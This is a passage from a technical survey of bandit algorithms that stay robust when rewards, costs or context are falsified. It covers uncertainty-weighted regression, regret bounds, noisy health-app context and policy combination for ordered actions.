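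| Multi-layer race | Lykouris and colleagues | weak | no | altered or clean rewards | H × (1 + KC) × (log T)² |
| BARBAR | Gupta and colleagues | weak | no | clean rewards | H (log T)² + KC |
| BARBAT | Hu and Chen | weak | no | clean rewards | H (log T)² + C |
| Tsallis-INF | Zimmert and Seldin | weak | no | altered rewards | H log T + √(C × H log T) |
| Tsallis-INF | Zimmert and Seldin | weak | no | clean rewards | H log T + C |
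| SAMBA | Liu, Wang and Fang | weak | no, but the step size depends on Δ₀ | clean rewards | (K log T + C) / Δ₀ |
| Phase elimination | Wang and colleagues | strong | no | clean rewards | √(KT) + KC² |
| Copies under a master | Wang and colleagues | strong | no | clean rewards | √(KC) × T^(2/3) or KC√T |
| EXP3 with bonuses, for arbitrary clean rewards | Yang and colleagues | strong | yes | clean or partly altered rewards | √(KT log K) + KC log T |

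## Weighting feedback by uncertainty when rewards depend on context

The algorithms compared above keep separate records for each arm, so a false click on one headline leaves the estimates for the others alone. A site that publishes hundreds of stories a day and picks one for each visitor can't work like that, because most combinations of story and visitor never occur twice. It can instead describe each combination by a list of d numbers, its features, and assume that the average reward is a weighted sum of them:

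average reward = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d.

The site has the features x before it chooses, but it has to learn the coefficients θ, which are the same for all stories and visitors.

Most of the defences described so far drop bad arms or show the same arms many times. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) points out that neither is possible if the available arms change in every round. Its algorithm handles changing arms, but when C is unknown its regret bound is of order C² × d√T. For a million rounds, that bound is too large to be useful once C exceeds about 30, even with a single feature.

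### How one false click spreads

The usual way to estimate the coefficients is ridge regression. It picks the θ that minimises

λ × (sum of the squared coefficients) + sum over past rounds of (observed reward − predicted reward)².

The constant λ keeps the coefficients moderate while data are scarce. The solution uses a d × d matrix, Σ = λI + (sum of xxᵀ over past rounds), which records how much data the learner has in each direction. From this matrix the learner also calculates how uncertain its prediction is for any features x:

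u(x) = √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x).

Suppose the news site describes each story by its share of politics and its share of sport, so a pure politics story is (1, 0). With λ = 1, after 99 pure politics stories and 3 pure sports stories, Σ is diagonal with entries 100 and 4. The uncertainty u is 1/√100 = 0.1 for politics and 1/√4 = 0.5 for sport. If a bot turns a non-click on one more politics story into a click, the coefficient for politics rises by 1/101, or about 0.01. If it does the same to a sports story instead, the coefficient for sport rises by 1/5 = 0.2. The false sports click also raises the prediction for a story that is half politics and half sport by 0.1, even though no feedback on such a story was false.

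The standard algorithm OFUL ("optimism in the face of uncertainty for linear bandits") makes this worse. Like UCB, it chooses the arm with the highest sum of predicted reward and margin of error. The margin here is β × u(x), where β is of order √d. OFUL therefore favors arms with unusual features, for which a single false reaction does the most damage.

The operator could add an allowance for corruption to β, as in the widened margins for separate arms, but the resulting guarantee is weak. False reactions to unusual features can distort the estimates so much that β has to grow in proportion to C. The regret is roughly β times the sum of the uncertainties, which grows with √T, so the corruption term is at least of order C√T. With a million rounds and C = 1,000, the bound is a million, which is as large as the number of rounds and therefore too large to guarantee anything.

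### Counting unusual observations for less

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, solve this problem by changing how much each observation counts. Their algorithm is called CW-OFUL, for "confidence-weighted OFUL". In each round, the learner

1. estimates the coefficients by ridge regression, in which the squared error of each past observation counts with its own weight w;
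2. chooses the available arm with the highest value of predicted reward + β × u(x);
3. observes the reward and stores it with the weight

w = min(1, α / u(x)).

The weights also enter the matrix, which becomes Σ = λI + (sum of w × xxᵀ). The operator sets the threshold α. An observation gets full weight if its uncertainty was at most α when the learner made the choice, and less if unusual features pushed its uncertainty above α.

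The weight depends only on the features, so the learner can compute it before the reward arrives. Even an adversary who sees the chosen arm and its clean reward can't increase a false reward's weight by choosing its value. The learner doesn't try to identify false rewards, so it never discards a genuine one for being surprising.

In the example with politics and sport, let α be 0.1. A politics story still counts in full, but the next sports story has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A false click on it raises the coefficient for sport by 0.2/4.2, or about 0.05, compared with 0.2 without the weights. Honest reactions lose weight too, so the site learns about new subjects more slowly. If it starts with no data on sport, it has to show about 180 sports stories before the next one counts in full, and those 180 together count as much as 99 unweighted ones.

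The weights put a cap on the total damage, for the following reason. If an adversary changes a reward by c, the prediction for any other features z shifts by at most

w × |c| × u(x) × u(z).

The definition of w keeps w × u(x) at or below α, and later data can only reduce u(x), so the bound continues to hold. All the false rewards together therefore shift the prediction for z by at most αC × u(z). If α is set to about √d/C, the shift is at most about √d × u(z), which is no larger in order than the margin the learner already needs to allow for chance. The operator therefore has to widen β only by a constant factor, however large C is.

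Weighting feedback by uncertainty makes the learner take longer to explore. Its regret in each round is at most 2β times the uncertainty of the arm it chose, so bounding its total regret requires adding up these uncertainties over all rounds.

- In rounds with full weight, they add up to at most the order of √(dT), as without corruption.
- In the other rounds, w × u = α, so u = w × u²/α. The sum of w × u² is only of order d log T, whatever the learner chooses. (After n full observations in one direction, u² is about 1/n, which adds up to about log T over all rounds, and there are d directions.) The uncertainties in these rounds therefore add up to about d/α, or √d × C.

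Multiplying both sums by β, which is of order √d, gives a regret of the order of

d√T + dC,

apart from logarithmic factors. With ten features, a million rounds and C = 1,000, each term is 10,000. If the best available arm always leads the others by at least Δ, the first term improves to d²/Δ.

Neither term can be much smaller in general. The first is necessary even when all feedback is honest. For the second, Bogunovic and colleagues proved in 2021 that a strong adversary can force a loss of order dC on any algorithm, even one that knows C. Their example has d unrelated arms, each with its own feature, so it is an ordinary bandit problem with K = d and a loss of order KC.

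Their own algorithm handles only a fixed, finite list of arms. In each phase it shows a selection of arms that covers all directions evenly, so that no single observation can shift the estimate much. Its corruption term is of order d^(3/2) × C, about three times that of CW-OFUL when there are ten features.

### If nobody knows the corruption budget

CW-OFUL needs C to set α. An operator who doesn't know C can use √T instead, which is 1,000 for a million rounds. Regret is then of order d√T if the true C is below √T, but there is no guarantee if C is larger. A value higher than √T protects against larger attacks, but the regret bound rises in proportion to that value even if every user is honest.

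This trade-off is unavoidable against a strong adversary, as He and colleagues prove. The previous section gave a similar result for separate arms, but with d features the adversary needs even less corruption. If a learner's regret on honest feedback is at most R, a budget of order R/d is enough to make its regret grow in proportion to T. Suppose a learner chooses among eleven unrelated arms for a million rounds, where one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the other ten appear to give 0. If its regret is at most 10,000, it can choose those ten at most 20,000 times in total, so on average it chooses at least one of them no more than 2,000 times. If that arm really gives 1, an adversary who knows which arm it is can replace its reward with 0 each time. This uses about 2,000 units of corruption, and the learner loses 0.5 in nearly all of the million rounds.

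This argument works only if the learner can neglect a direction. If visitors' features vary so much that even a greedy learner keeps collecting data in every direction, the adversary can't keep the learner from finding the good arm. Bogunovic and colleagues proved that in this case simple greedy regression has a corruption term proportional to C, even though the algorithm isn't given C. A site can't count on such variety, especially if some visitor features rarely occur.

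Not knowing C adds little to the regret against a weak adversary, too. Wei, Dann and Zimmert published a general method in 2022 that removes the need to know C, and Liu and colleagues found that it increases the regret by one factor of log T. Applied to CW-OFUL, the method keeps the regret on the order of d√T + dC, where C is now the weak budget.

### What random choice saves

CW-OFUL always chooses the arm with the highest sum, so anyone who knows the past rounds can predict its choice. This lets a weak adversary target its corruption as precisely as a strong one. For a fixed list of arms, Liu and colleagues show that a learner that chooses at random can reduce the corruption term from dC to √d × C when C is the weak budget. With 100 features and C = 1,000, the term falls from 100,000 to 10,000.

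Their algorithm works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of a phase it calculates a G-optimal design, a set of probabilities for the remaining arms that makes the largest uncertainty among them as small as possible. It draws an arm with these probabilities in every round of the phase. At the end, it drops every arm whose estimated reward trails the best by more than

8√(d log(KT/δ) / m) + 2Z/m,

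where m is the length of the phase, δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and Z is the allowance for corruption. The operator sets Z to √d × C for the weak budget or to dC for the strong one.

The two allowances differ because a corrupted reward shifts the estimates much more on some draws than on others. Changing the reward in one round by 1 can move an arm's estimate by up to d/m, but the average move over the random draw is at most √d/m. A strong adversary can wait for the draws that move the estimate most. A weak adversary can't pick its draws this way, so its effect is limited to the average.

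Earlier elimination algorithms use similar designs but fix only how often to show each arm in a phase. If they show the arms in a predictable order, a weak adversary can still force a loss of order dC. Drawing the arm at random in every round prevents this. Liu and colleagues also show that no algorithm can improve on √d × C against a weak adversary by more than logarithmic factors. Their paper leaves open whether the same improvement is possible when the arms change from round to round.

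They also use defences against corruption for a problem that involves no adversary. A site may have put a lot of effort into predicting clicks on its most popular stories and very little into the rest, so that its linear model is accurate for good arms and poor for bad ones. Suppose the error for each arm is at most ρ times its gap. Treated as corruption, these errors add up to at most ρ × regret. A learner with regret of at most A√T + dC, for some constant A, then satisfies

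regret ≤ A√T + dρ × regret.

If ρ is at most 1/(2d), the regret is therefore at most 2A√T, so the errors at most double it. A specialised algorithm tolerates a ρ of order 1/√d. With 100 features, that is about 0.1, so the model's error on a story with a gap of 0.2 can be about 0.02. For a ρ much above 1/√d, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

### When the coefficients change as well

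All these methods assume that the coefficients θ stay the same. In the adversarial version of the problem, an adversary may choose new ones in every round, and a strong adversary then falsifies the rewards the learner observes. Liu and colleagues proved the first bounds for this combination that grow linearly with C. Their bound was again d√T + √d × C against a weak adversary, and √(d³T) + dC against a strong one. With 100 features and a million rounds, the first term of the strong-adversary bound is a million, so the bound guarantees nothing, whereas d√T would be 100,000.

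In October 2026, Di and Gu closed this gap. The obstacle was the one described earlier: a strong adversary can wait until the learner draws a rare arm, whose reward then gets a very large importance weight. With linear rewards, a learner that has drawn arm j estimates the reward of every arm i as

observed reward × xᵢᵀ G⁻¹ xⱼ,

where G is the average of xxᵀ under the current probabilities. If the learner draws an arm with probability p, the factor in front of its own reward can be as large as 1/p.

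Di and Gu give each arm a limit r, which is at least 1 and never decreases. The learner divides the observation by the limit of the arm it drew and adjusts G so that the estimates remain correct on average. The limits are large enough that one unit of corruption can shift the estimate for arm i by at most 3rᵢ, whichever arm the learner drew. Over all rounds, the adversary can therefore shift the total for arm i by at most 3C × rᵢ, where rᵢ is the arm's final limit. The learner gives each arm a bonus that covers this shift and the chance errors in the arm's estimates.

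For unrelated arms, the limit has to be at least about 1/p, where p is the lowest probability with which the learner has drawn the arm so far, so a false reward can still have a large effect. If p has fallen to 0.01 and C is 50, the adversary may be able to shift the arm's total by 15,000, and the bonus has to be at least that large. But the shift in an arm's estimate no longer depends on which arm the learner drew, so one bonus per arm is enough. The bonuses that Yang and colleagues added to EXP3 work similarly for separate arms. Because the learner raises the limits only as far as necessary, the part of the bonuses that covers corruption adds only about dC to the regret, ignoring logarithmic factors.

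For a list of K arms, the resulting bound is

√(dT log K) + dC.

If the arms form a continuous range, the learner can replace it with a fine grid, and the bound becomes d√T + dC.

According to the paper's statement on AI use, the language models Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the core of the algorithm and the main proof strategy and worked out the derivations. Di and Gu formulated the problem, guided the work and checked the proofs.

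The result settles how much regret is necessary, but it doesn't yet give operators a practical algorithm. With ten features and a million rounds, the grid for a continuous range can have about 10⁶³ points. Even with a short list of arms, the learner has to solve a difficult optimisation problem in every round, and nobody has found a fast method that provably solves it. Liu and colleagues have an algorithm for continuous ranges that runs in reasonable time, but its bound is d³√T + d^(5/2) × C. With ten features, that multiplies √T by 1,000 instead of 10 and C by about 316 instead of 10. All of these algorithms for a strong adversary require C as an input.

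### Rewards with extreme values

CW-OFUL's guarantee assumes that uncorrupted rewards rarely lie far from their average, so it doesn't cover heavy-tailed rewards such as a shop's revenue per visitor. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. This limits how much any single reward can change the estimates.

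Before applying the loss, the learner divides each error by a scale that increases with the uncertainty of the features and with C. An observation with unusual features therefore has less influence, much as in CW-OFUL. The learner also updates its estimates using only the latest observation, so the computing time per round stays constant. An earlier method by Yu and colleagues (2025) had to reprocess all past observations in every round.

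The regret bound depends on how extreme the rewards can be. Let ε be a number between 0 and 1 such that the average of |noise|^(1+ε) is finite. If ε is 1, the noise has a finite variance and the bound is the familiar d√T + dC. If ε is only 0.5, the bound is of the order of

d × T^(2/3) + d × T^(1/6) × C.

For a million rounds, T^(1/6) is 10, so each unit of corruption can add ten times as much regret as it would with finite variance. The algorithm also has guarantees when C is unknown, but the lower bound of He and colleagues still applies, so these guarantees can't cover arbitrarily large attacks by a strong adversary.

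### Contexts that evolve over time

A reader who has just opened three football stories will probably still be interested in football a minute later. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli, 2026) considers sets of arms that change gradually, as in this example. It assumes that each set depends only on the previous one and that the influence of the past shrinks by a factor b in each round.

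The method turns this into a problem with a fixed list of arms. For any set of coefficients θ, the learner finds the arm that scores highest under θ in each situation and averages the features of those arms over the long run. These averages serve as the fixed arms for an ordinary linear bandit algorithm. When the algorithm selects one, the learner shows the arm that scores highest under the corresponding θ in the current situation. It withholds each reward from the algorithm for slightly more than log T / (1 − b) rounds, so that the feedback behind a choice has little to do with the situation at the time. For b = 0.9 and a million rounds, the delay is about 140 rounds.

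With honest feedback, the regret is of order d√(T log T / (1 − b)) if the learner has to discover the long-run averages itself. For b = 0.9, the slow change multiplies the regret by about 3. Buyukkalayci and colleagues say that the method also extends to corrupted rewards, because a corruption-resistant algorithm can replace the ordinary one. This would let a site use methods that require a fixed list of arms, but only if its own choices don't influence what readers want next. The features must also be genuine, since false context is a separate problem.

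### False costs

Some learners have a limited budget, and attackers may falsify the recorded costs as well as the rewards. Suppose an advertising platform pays up to €1 for each showing of an advert and has €20,000 for 100,000 rounds. If false records repeatedly understate the cost of an expensive advert, the platform favours that advert and overestimates its remaining budget. If they overstate costs, the platform stops too early.

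*Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a weak adversary and converts false costs into units of reward, so that one corruption budget covers both false costs and false rewards. The conversion rate can be the number of rounds divided by the spending budget, here 100,000/20,000 = 5. Hiding €1 of cost therefore uses as much of the corruption budget as falsifying five clicks.

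The learner gives spending a weight, which rises when recorded spending runs ahead of €0.20 per round and falls when it lags behind. It chooses the arm with the highest predicted reward, minus the predicted cost multiplied by this weight, plus a margin of error that allows for corruption. It stops as soon as less than €1 is left, so its recorded spending never exceeds the budget. True spending can exceed the budget only by the amount that false records have hidden. An operator who is sure that this amount is at most €500 can stop at €19,500 to guarantee staying within €20,000, but may give up some rewards by leaving €500 unspent.

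The model also assumes that only a few features matter, though the learner doesn't know which. The learner estimates the features' effects with a version of the Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero or close to it. If n observations of an arm contain false rewards that add up to C, the predictions for that arm shift by at most a multiple of C/n. The allowance in active arm elimination has the same form.

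How much regret this causes depends on how the learner collects its data. If it sets aside some rounds to try arms at random and learns only from those, the regret is of the order of

T^(2/3) + C × T^(1/3),

where C is now the assumed limit on corruption and the budget grows in proportion to T. In the example, T^(1/3) is about 46. If the learner can use all its data, the order falls to √T + C. But this requires the visitors who happen to see each arm to be varied enough, and the operator can't ensure that by having varied visitors overall, because the learner decides who sees what.

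### Rewards that are not linear

A linear model can't represent, for example, a pattern in which readers of about 40 click more than younger or older readers. In 2023, Ye and colleagues extended uncertainty weighting to nonlinear reward models, and others have since adapted it to learners that compare two options at a time. Di and Gu list both among the methods that build on CW-OFUL.

*Taming the Monster Every Context* uses a different method, which works with almost any kind of prediction model. The learner divides time into epochs and fits the model once per epoch, on data from the previous epoch. This takes on the order of log T fits, and even fewer if T is known in advance. For each visitor, the learner sets the probabilities of the arms to balance high predicted reward against good coverage. Coverage is good if any two models whose predictions match on the arms the learner is likely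 to draw also roughly match on the others. The analysis extends to corrupted rewards, where C is the number of corrupted rounds. But the basic guarantee assumes that visitors arrive independently from a fixed population, whereas CW-OFUL allows the available arms to change in any way from round to round.

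## When the context is false and actions follow an order

The learners in the previous section could rely on the features they saw, even when someone falsified the rewards. In other cases, the reward is true but the learner had false information about the user or the situation. For example, a faulty laboratory machine may print the wrong blood test result. The doctor chooses a treatment based on that result and later observes correctly whether the patient recovers. Or a health app asks its user every morning how she feels, and she taps the first answer to dismiss the question. The app then suggests an exercise that doesn't suit her and correctly records that she skipped it.

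False context leads to a bad choice straight away. It also harms later choices, because the learner records a true reward under the wrong context. Suppose half of all patients carry a marker. Treatment A helps 80% of carriers and 20% of the others, while B helps 30% of both groups. With correct tests, a doctor who gives A to carriers and B to the others helps 55% of patients. Now suppose the test gives a random result for a share p of patients. Half of the random results are right by chance, so A helps 0.8 − 0.3p of those with a positive result and 0.2 + 0.3p of those with a negative one. For p = 20%, following the test helps 52% of patients. No learner can recover the lost 3 percentage points unless it can tell which results are false. If p is above a third, A beats B even after a negative result, so the doctor should ignore the test and give everyone A.

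### Choosing whether to use the context

*Online learning with Corrupted context* (Bouneffouf, 2020) models this situation. Each round has a fixed probability that an unknown function replaces the context with a useless one. The learner can't undo the change, and the proposed algorithm doesn't try to detect it. It runs two versions of Thompson sampling, one that assumes rewards are linear in the features and one that ignores the context. A third copy treats these two policies as arms and chooses which one to follow. Both policies learn from every reward, so a round with false context still improves the context-free estimates.

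Ignoring the context is hardly necessary when it is a single yes-or-no test. A learner that keeps separate records for positive and negative results would learn that A is better after either. With hundreds of features, a learner that uses them needs much more data to learn that they are of little use, so one that ignores them settles on an action sooner.

Bouneffouf tested the algorithm on four public data sets. The learner guesses the class of each record and gets a reward of 1 if the guess is right. Random values replaced the context in 5%, 25%, 75% or 95% of cases. The table shows the average percentage of wrong guesses.

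| Data set | Features | Without context | With context | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 95 | 70.5 | 65.5 | 63.4 |
| CNAE-9 | 857 | 79.9 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| Internet Advertisements | 1,558 | 19.2 | 16.2 | 15.2 |
| Poker Hand | 11 | 62.3 | 58.8 | 57.2 |

The combined method gains one to three percentage points over the contextual one. On Covertype the gain is smaller than the reported spread of the results. The averages also don't show that the learner without context made the fewest mistakes when 95% of the Covertype contexts were false.

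The regret bound is the sum of two known bounds, one roughly of order √(T^(1+ε)) for the contextual policy, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1, and one of order log T for choosing between the policies. The bound is the same whether 5% or 95% of the contexts are false, which is a reason to doubt it. The proof takes the contextual part from a theorem that assumes true contexts. It also treats the two policies as arms with fixed average rewards, although both improve as they learn. The lower bound, of order √(dT) for d features, applies to the best case, in which every context is true.

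### Context that is inaccurate but not useless

A false context may still contain some information. In the Sense2Stop study, a program uses body sensors to estimate, minute by minute, whether someone trying to quit smoking is stressed. Guo, Xu and Murphy (2023) use this example in *Online learning in bandits with predicted context* to motivate a model in which the learner sees the true context plus a random error, but the reward depends on the true context.

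Such errors make the context look less important than it is. In the blood-test example, the true difference in A's success rate between carriers and others is 60 percentage points, but with 20% random results it appears to be 48. Statisticians call this attenuation and can correct for it with a standard formula if they know the variance of the error. But the formula fails for a bandit, because the learner uses the inaccurate reading to choose its arm. Suppose the app suggests a breathing exercise whenever the stress reading is high. The records for that exercise then contain too many readings that were high by mistake, so the errors no longer average to zero.

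Guo and colleagues' algorithm, MEB (measurement error bandit), therefore applies importance weighting to each record, as EXP3 does. Its regret is of order d × T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the benchmark must also give every arm a fixed minimum probability, as many clinical trials require, the regret falls to order d√T. The guarantee assumes that the errors average zero and are too small to change which arm is best, and that the learner knows or can estimate their variance.

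Without the last assumption, regret can grow in proportion to T even for a learner that knows the coefficients. In an example by Guo and colleagues, the true context is 0.2 or −0.2, and the better arm earns 0.2 while the other earns −0.2. The learner's reading of the context has the right sign 60% of the time, so the learner picks the wrong arm in 40% of rounds. Each wrong pick loses 0.4, for a total of 1,600 over 10,000 rounds.

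They also simulated HeartSteps, a 42-day trial of an app that encourages physical activity, and added errors to the app's estimate of how much its earlier suggestions had burdened the user. With an error variance of 1 and little noise in the rewards (a variance of 0.1), MEB lost 0.085 per round and a linear version of UCB lost 0.316. But at the actual trial's noise variance of 5, MEB lost 1.458 and UCB only 0.918. Correcting the context helps little if the rewards are so noisy that the learner can barely estimate anything. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses a simulation based on the same trial to test confidence intervals for what the app learns. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 94.7% to 95.6% of the time, though they widened as the error grew.

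Careless answers don't fit this model, since nothing makes them average out to the truth. One option is to avoid asking users for answers. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, a 2025 paper, describes a health-app trial that doesn't use self-reports as the reward because they burden users, are often missing and may measure behaviour poorly. The app instead records whether the user opens it within 30 minutes of arriving at a restaurant or grocery store. An app that depends on how a user feels has fewer alternatives to asking, but it may be able to infer some of this from what worked before.

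### Using the order of the actions

People changing a habit often go through stages, such as preparing for the change and then maintaining it, and need different help at each one. In *A New Bandit Setting Balancing Information from State Evolution and Corrupted Context*, Galozy, Nowaczyk and Ohlsson (2022) assume that a hidden state of this kind determines which arm, such as an exercise, is best. The context reveals the state, except when it is randomly replaced with a useless one. Past rewards also provide information if users usually move from one stage to the next, because the last exercise that worked then suggests which one to try now. The first version of the paper appeared in 2020 as *Corrupted Contextual Bandits with Action Order Constraints*.

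Their algorithm, COMBINE-UCB, has a contextual policy that all users share, a separate context-free policy for each user, and a referee for each user that chooses between the two. The referee is a gradient bandit, which means that it stores a preference for each policy and adjusts it after every reward. If the contextual policy's preference is higher by D, the referee picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−D)), which is about 95% for D = 3. In each round, for each user, the algorithm

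1. reads the context and lets the referee pick a policy;
2. if the referee picks the contextual policy, chooses the arm with LinUCB;
3. otherwise chooses, from a shortlist, the arm with the highest sum of recent average reward and margin of error;
4. observes the reward, and after a success adds 1 to an entry in that user's matrix of links between arms;
5. updates the policy that made the choice, but not the other one;
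6. adjusts the referee's preferences;
7. draws up the next shortlist.

The matrix has a row for each arm and a column for each arm that might follow it. All entries start at 1. Step 4 uses the row of the last arm that worked before the most recent failure, and the column of the arm that has just succeeded. The shortlist comes from the same row. After a success it contains only the arm with the highest entry, and each consecutive failure adds the arm with the next highest.

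Suppose an app offers four exercises of increasing difficulty, and a user is on exercise 2. She once reached exercise 3 but slipped back after an illness. Her row for exercise 2 has the entries 2, 1, 4 and 1. This morning she is ready for exercise 3 again, but she carelessly taps "exhausted", an answer that usually goes with exercise 1. The referee still treats both policies equally, so each has a 50% chance of being chosen.

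If the referee picks the contextual policy, the app suggests exercise 1 and she skips it. With the step size of 0.5 that Galozy and colleagues use, the contextual policy's preference falls by 0.25 and the other's rises by 0.25, so the app will trust her next answer with a probability of 38%. The shortlist now contains exercises 3 and 1, which have the highest entries in her row. Suppose her own policy has tried exercise 3 four times and exercise 1 sixteen times, with recent averages of 0.2 and 0.4. In round 30 the sums are 1.50 for exercise 3 and 1.05 for exercise 1, so this policy suggests exercise 3. She does it, so the link from exercise 2 to exercise 3 rises to 5 and the probability of trusting her answers falls to 29%.

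The referee scores the policies by their results and does not check whether an answer was true. If it had picked her own policy that morning, the app would have again suggested exercise 2, which she has outgrown. She would have skipped that too, and the app's trust in her answers would have risen to 62%, even though the answer she had just given was false.

### Where combining helps and where it doesn't

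Galozy and colleagues simulated two groups of ten users each for 2,500 rounds. Users in group A always provided correct context, but their state changed quickly. Those in group B provided useless context, and their state changed slowly. The team also used three public data sets in which classes follow each other in time: activities of two people in a smart home, movements of five people wearing sensors, and hourly air quality at 12 stations in Beijing. As in Bouneffouf's tests, the learner had to guess the class, and random values replaced some of the contexts. The table shows the average regret, with the number of rounds in brackets. COMBINE-softmax is a variant whose context-free policy draws the next arm at random according to learned links, without a margin of error. Here all users share one matrix.

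| Method | Group A (2,500) | Group B (2,500) | Smart home (15,000) | Movements (30,000) | Air quality (35,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB alone | 49 | 1,992 | 4,915 | 13,670 | 19,513 |
| UCB for changing rewards alone | 2,075 | 197 | 4,601 | 21,027 | 25,202 |
| Both, without the matrix | 74 | 206 | 4,084 | 10,839 | 19,684 |
| COMBINE-UCB | 24 | 181 | 4,189 | 12,806 | 19,709 |
| COMBINE-softmax, shared matrix | 25 | 128 | 1,295 | 2,655 | 15,584 |

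Each single policy fails badly on one of the two simulated groups, while the combinations handle both. COMBINE-UCB even beats LinUCB on group A, where the context is perfect, because LinUCB trains one model on both groups, including the useless contexts from group B. In COMBINE-UCB, the referee soon stops picking the contextual policy for users in group B, so their contexts no longer reach the shared model. When Galozy and colleagues trained the shared model on all the data, regret on group A became sensitive to how strongly the learner's choices influenced the users' state.

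On the real data, the matrix did not help COMBINE-UCB, which did slightly worse than the same two policies without the matrix on two data sets and clearly worse on the third. On air quality, LinUCB alone also did slightly better than COMBINE-UCB. Galozy and colleagues blame the margin of error, which makes the context-free policy keep trying arms that rarely follow the last one. The variant without this margin did far better. But the smart-home data favour any method that relies on the past, because the researchers converted them to one record per minute, and people seldom change activity from one minute to the next. Air quality fluctuates more, and on that data set COMBINE-softmax beat the purely contextual methods only when more than 5% of the contexts were false.

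Combining policies also failed in simulations where all users had the same moderate level of false context and the same rate of change. Each policy did well at some times and badly at others, and the referee kept switching between them. The result was an average of the two, so the better policy alone would have had less regret. But the referee reacts quickly to recent rewards, which helps when conditions change. When the share of false contexts jumped between 0% and 90% during a run, the combinations did better than any single policy.

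Galozy and colleagues calculate how the referee's probabilities evolve, but they give no regret bound for the whole algorithm. None of the tests involved actual users of a health app.

### Finding out which state the user is in

Later researchers have looked for better ways to infer the hidden state from rewards. In *Information-Gathering in Latent Bandits*, Galozy and Nowaczyk (2022) assume that the learner already knows how rewards depend on the state and how the state tends to change, perhaps from past data. In their example, action and adventure films earn similar rewards in two different states, so recommending them doesn't reveal which state the viewer is in. Drama films earn different rewards in the two states, so recommending one may earn less now but helps the learner choose better afterwards. Their algorithm estimates whether this is worthwhile, and it had lower regret than earlier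 methods on simulated and real recommendation data. COMBINE-UCB doesn't need this prior knowledge, but it can't choose an arm for the information it would provide.

*Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits* (Jin, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that also needs no prior knowledge and sees no context except its own past choices and rewards. It gives LinUCB the last arm chosen and the resulting reward as context, but these may not be enough to identify the better arm. If arm 0 yields 0.4 in two states while arm 1 yields 0.3 in one and 0.5 in the other, a reward of 0.4 from arm 0 doesn't show which arm is better. The learner therefore occasionally tries both arms in a row and uses the pair of rewards to identify the state.

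The system also has to decide how often to test. For two states, Jin and colleagues bound the regret per round by the regret from one test divided by the number of rounds between tests, plus a term for the risk that the state has changed since the last test. If a test adds 0.2 to the regret, a wrong arm adds 0.4 and the state changes in 1% of rounds, it is best to test about every ten rounds. Their algorithm also tests when a reward is surprising or when the two arms look almost equally good.

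In simulations with 20,000 rounds, ten states and a 1% chance that the state would change each round, this algorithm had a regret of 708, compared with 1,477 for the best conventional method. It lost its advantage when the state changed in half the rounds, because the state often changed between the two trials. With very noisy rewards, its regret was 4,118, more than twice that of a conventional method that gives old data less and less weight.

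Such a learner asks the user no questions, so careless answers can't mislead it, but its own estimate of the state can be wrong. *Non-Stationary Latent Auto-Regressive Bandits* (2024) treats this error as another case of false context. The learner estimates the hidden state from past rewards and passes the estimate to a linear bandit as context, so an error in the estimate corrupts the context. Jin and colleagues also assume that the learner's choices don't influence the state, which rules out exercises that help a user reach the next stage.

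### If an adversary chooses the false context

In the work of Bouneffouf and of Galozy and colleagues, contexts are false at random. A deliberate attacker would choose which contexts to falsify, and Garcelon and colleagues have shown that such an attacker can easily steer linear contextual bandits. None of the work on ordered actions tests an adversary who knows the order, so the following is an inference from how COMBINE-UCB works.

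Suppose a user's stage changes every 20 rounds. Within a stage, the exercise that worked last time is still right, so the app needs her answers mainly when the stage changes. If 5% of answers are false at random, a false answer coincides with a change only about once in 400 rounds. An adversary who can predict the changes could tell the same number of lies but time one for every change. The context-free policy is also wrong then, so the referee has no good policy to pick. The adversary might have to repeat each lie for a round or two, until the context-free policy would have found the new exercise anyway. Even so, a small share of false answers could remove most of the benefit of asking the user.

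The adversary would gain much less by building up trust before lying. Even if the contextual policy has been right for 1,000 rounds in which the other policy would have failed, about 15 failures bring the referee's trust in it back to 50%.

The shared matrix looks like an easier target because it adds up successes from all users and its entries never fall. If honest users have reported 500 successes with exercise 3 after exercise 2, a few fake accounts would put exercise 4 first on everyone's shortlist by reporting more than 500 successes with it after exercise 2. This requires false rewards as well as false context, but someone who runs fake accounts controls both. The app could limit how much each account adds to the matrix.

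Yang and Ren (2021), in *Robust Bandit Learning with Imperfect Context*, do allow for an adversary who modifies the context, but they assume no order among the arms. They propose two cautious rules. One chooses the arm with the best reward in the worst case, and the other chooses the arm with the smallest regret in the worst case. The two can disagree when, for example, any blood test may be false. If treatment A helps only 20% of patients in the worst case and B helps 30%, the first rule picks B. But if wrongly giving A loses 10 percentage points and wrongly giving B loses 50, the second rule picks A. Over time, both rules do as well as they would if the learner knew from the start how rewards depend on context. This requires the learner to find out the true context at the end of each round, which a hospital can do by repeating a blood test but an app may never be able to do when the context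 is how its user felt.

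## Clicks, ranked lists and comparisons as feedback

In the models so far, the learner shows one arm and records one reward. But a search page shows several results at once, and people who can't give a film a score can often say which of two films they prefer. The learner then has to infer rewards from clicks on a list or from comparisons, and one false reaction can distort its estimates for several arms.

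### Reading a list from the top

In the cascade model, a user reads a ranked list from the top, clicks the first attractive result and stops. Each item attracts a fixed share of the users who look at it, whatever else is on the list. The learner's reward is 1 if the user clicks on anything and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a site lists a pizzeria, a noodle bar and a café, in that order, and they attract 50%, 30% and 20% of the users who look at them. The pizzeria gets a click in 50% of searches. Only the other half of users reach the noodle bar, so it gets a click in 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% of searches. The café gets a click in 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 7% of searches. In total, the site gets a click in 72% of searches. This total depends on which restaurants are listed, but not on their order.

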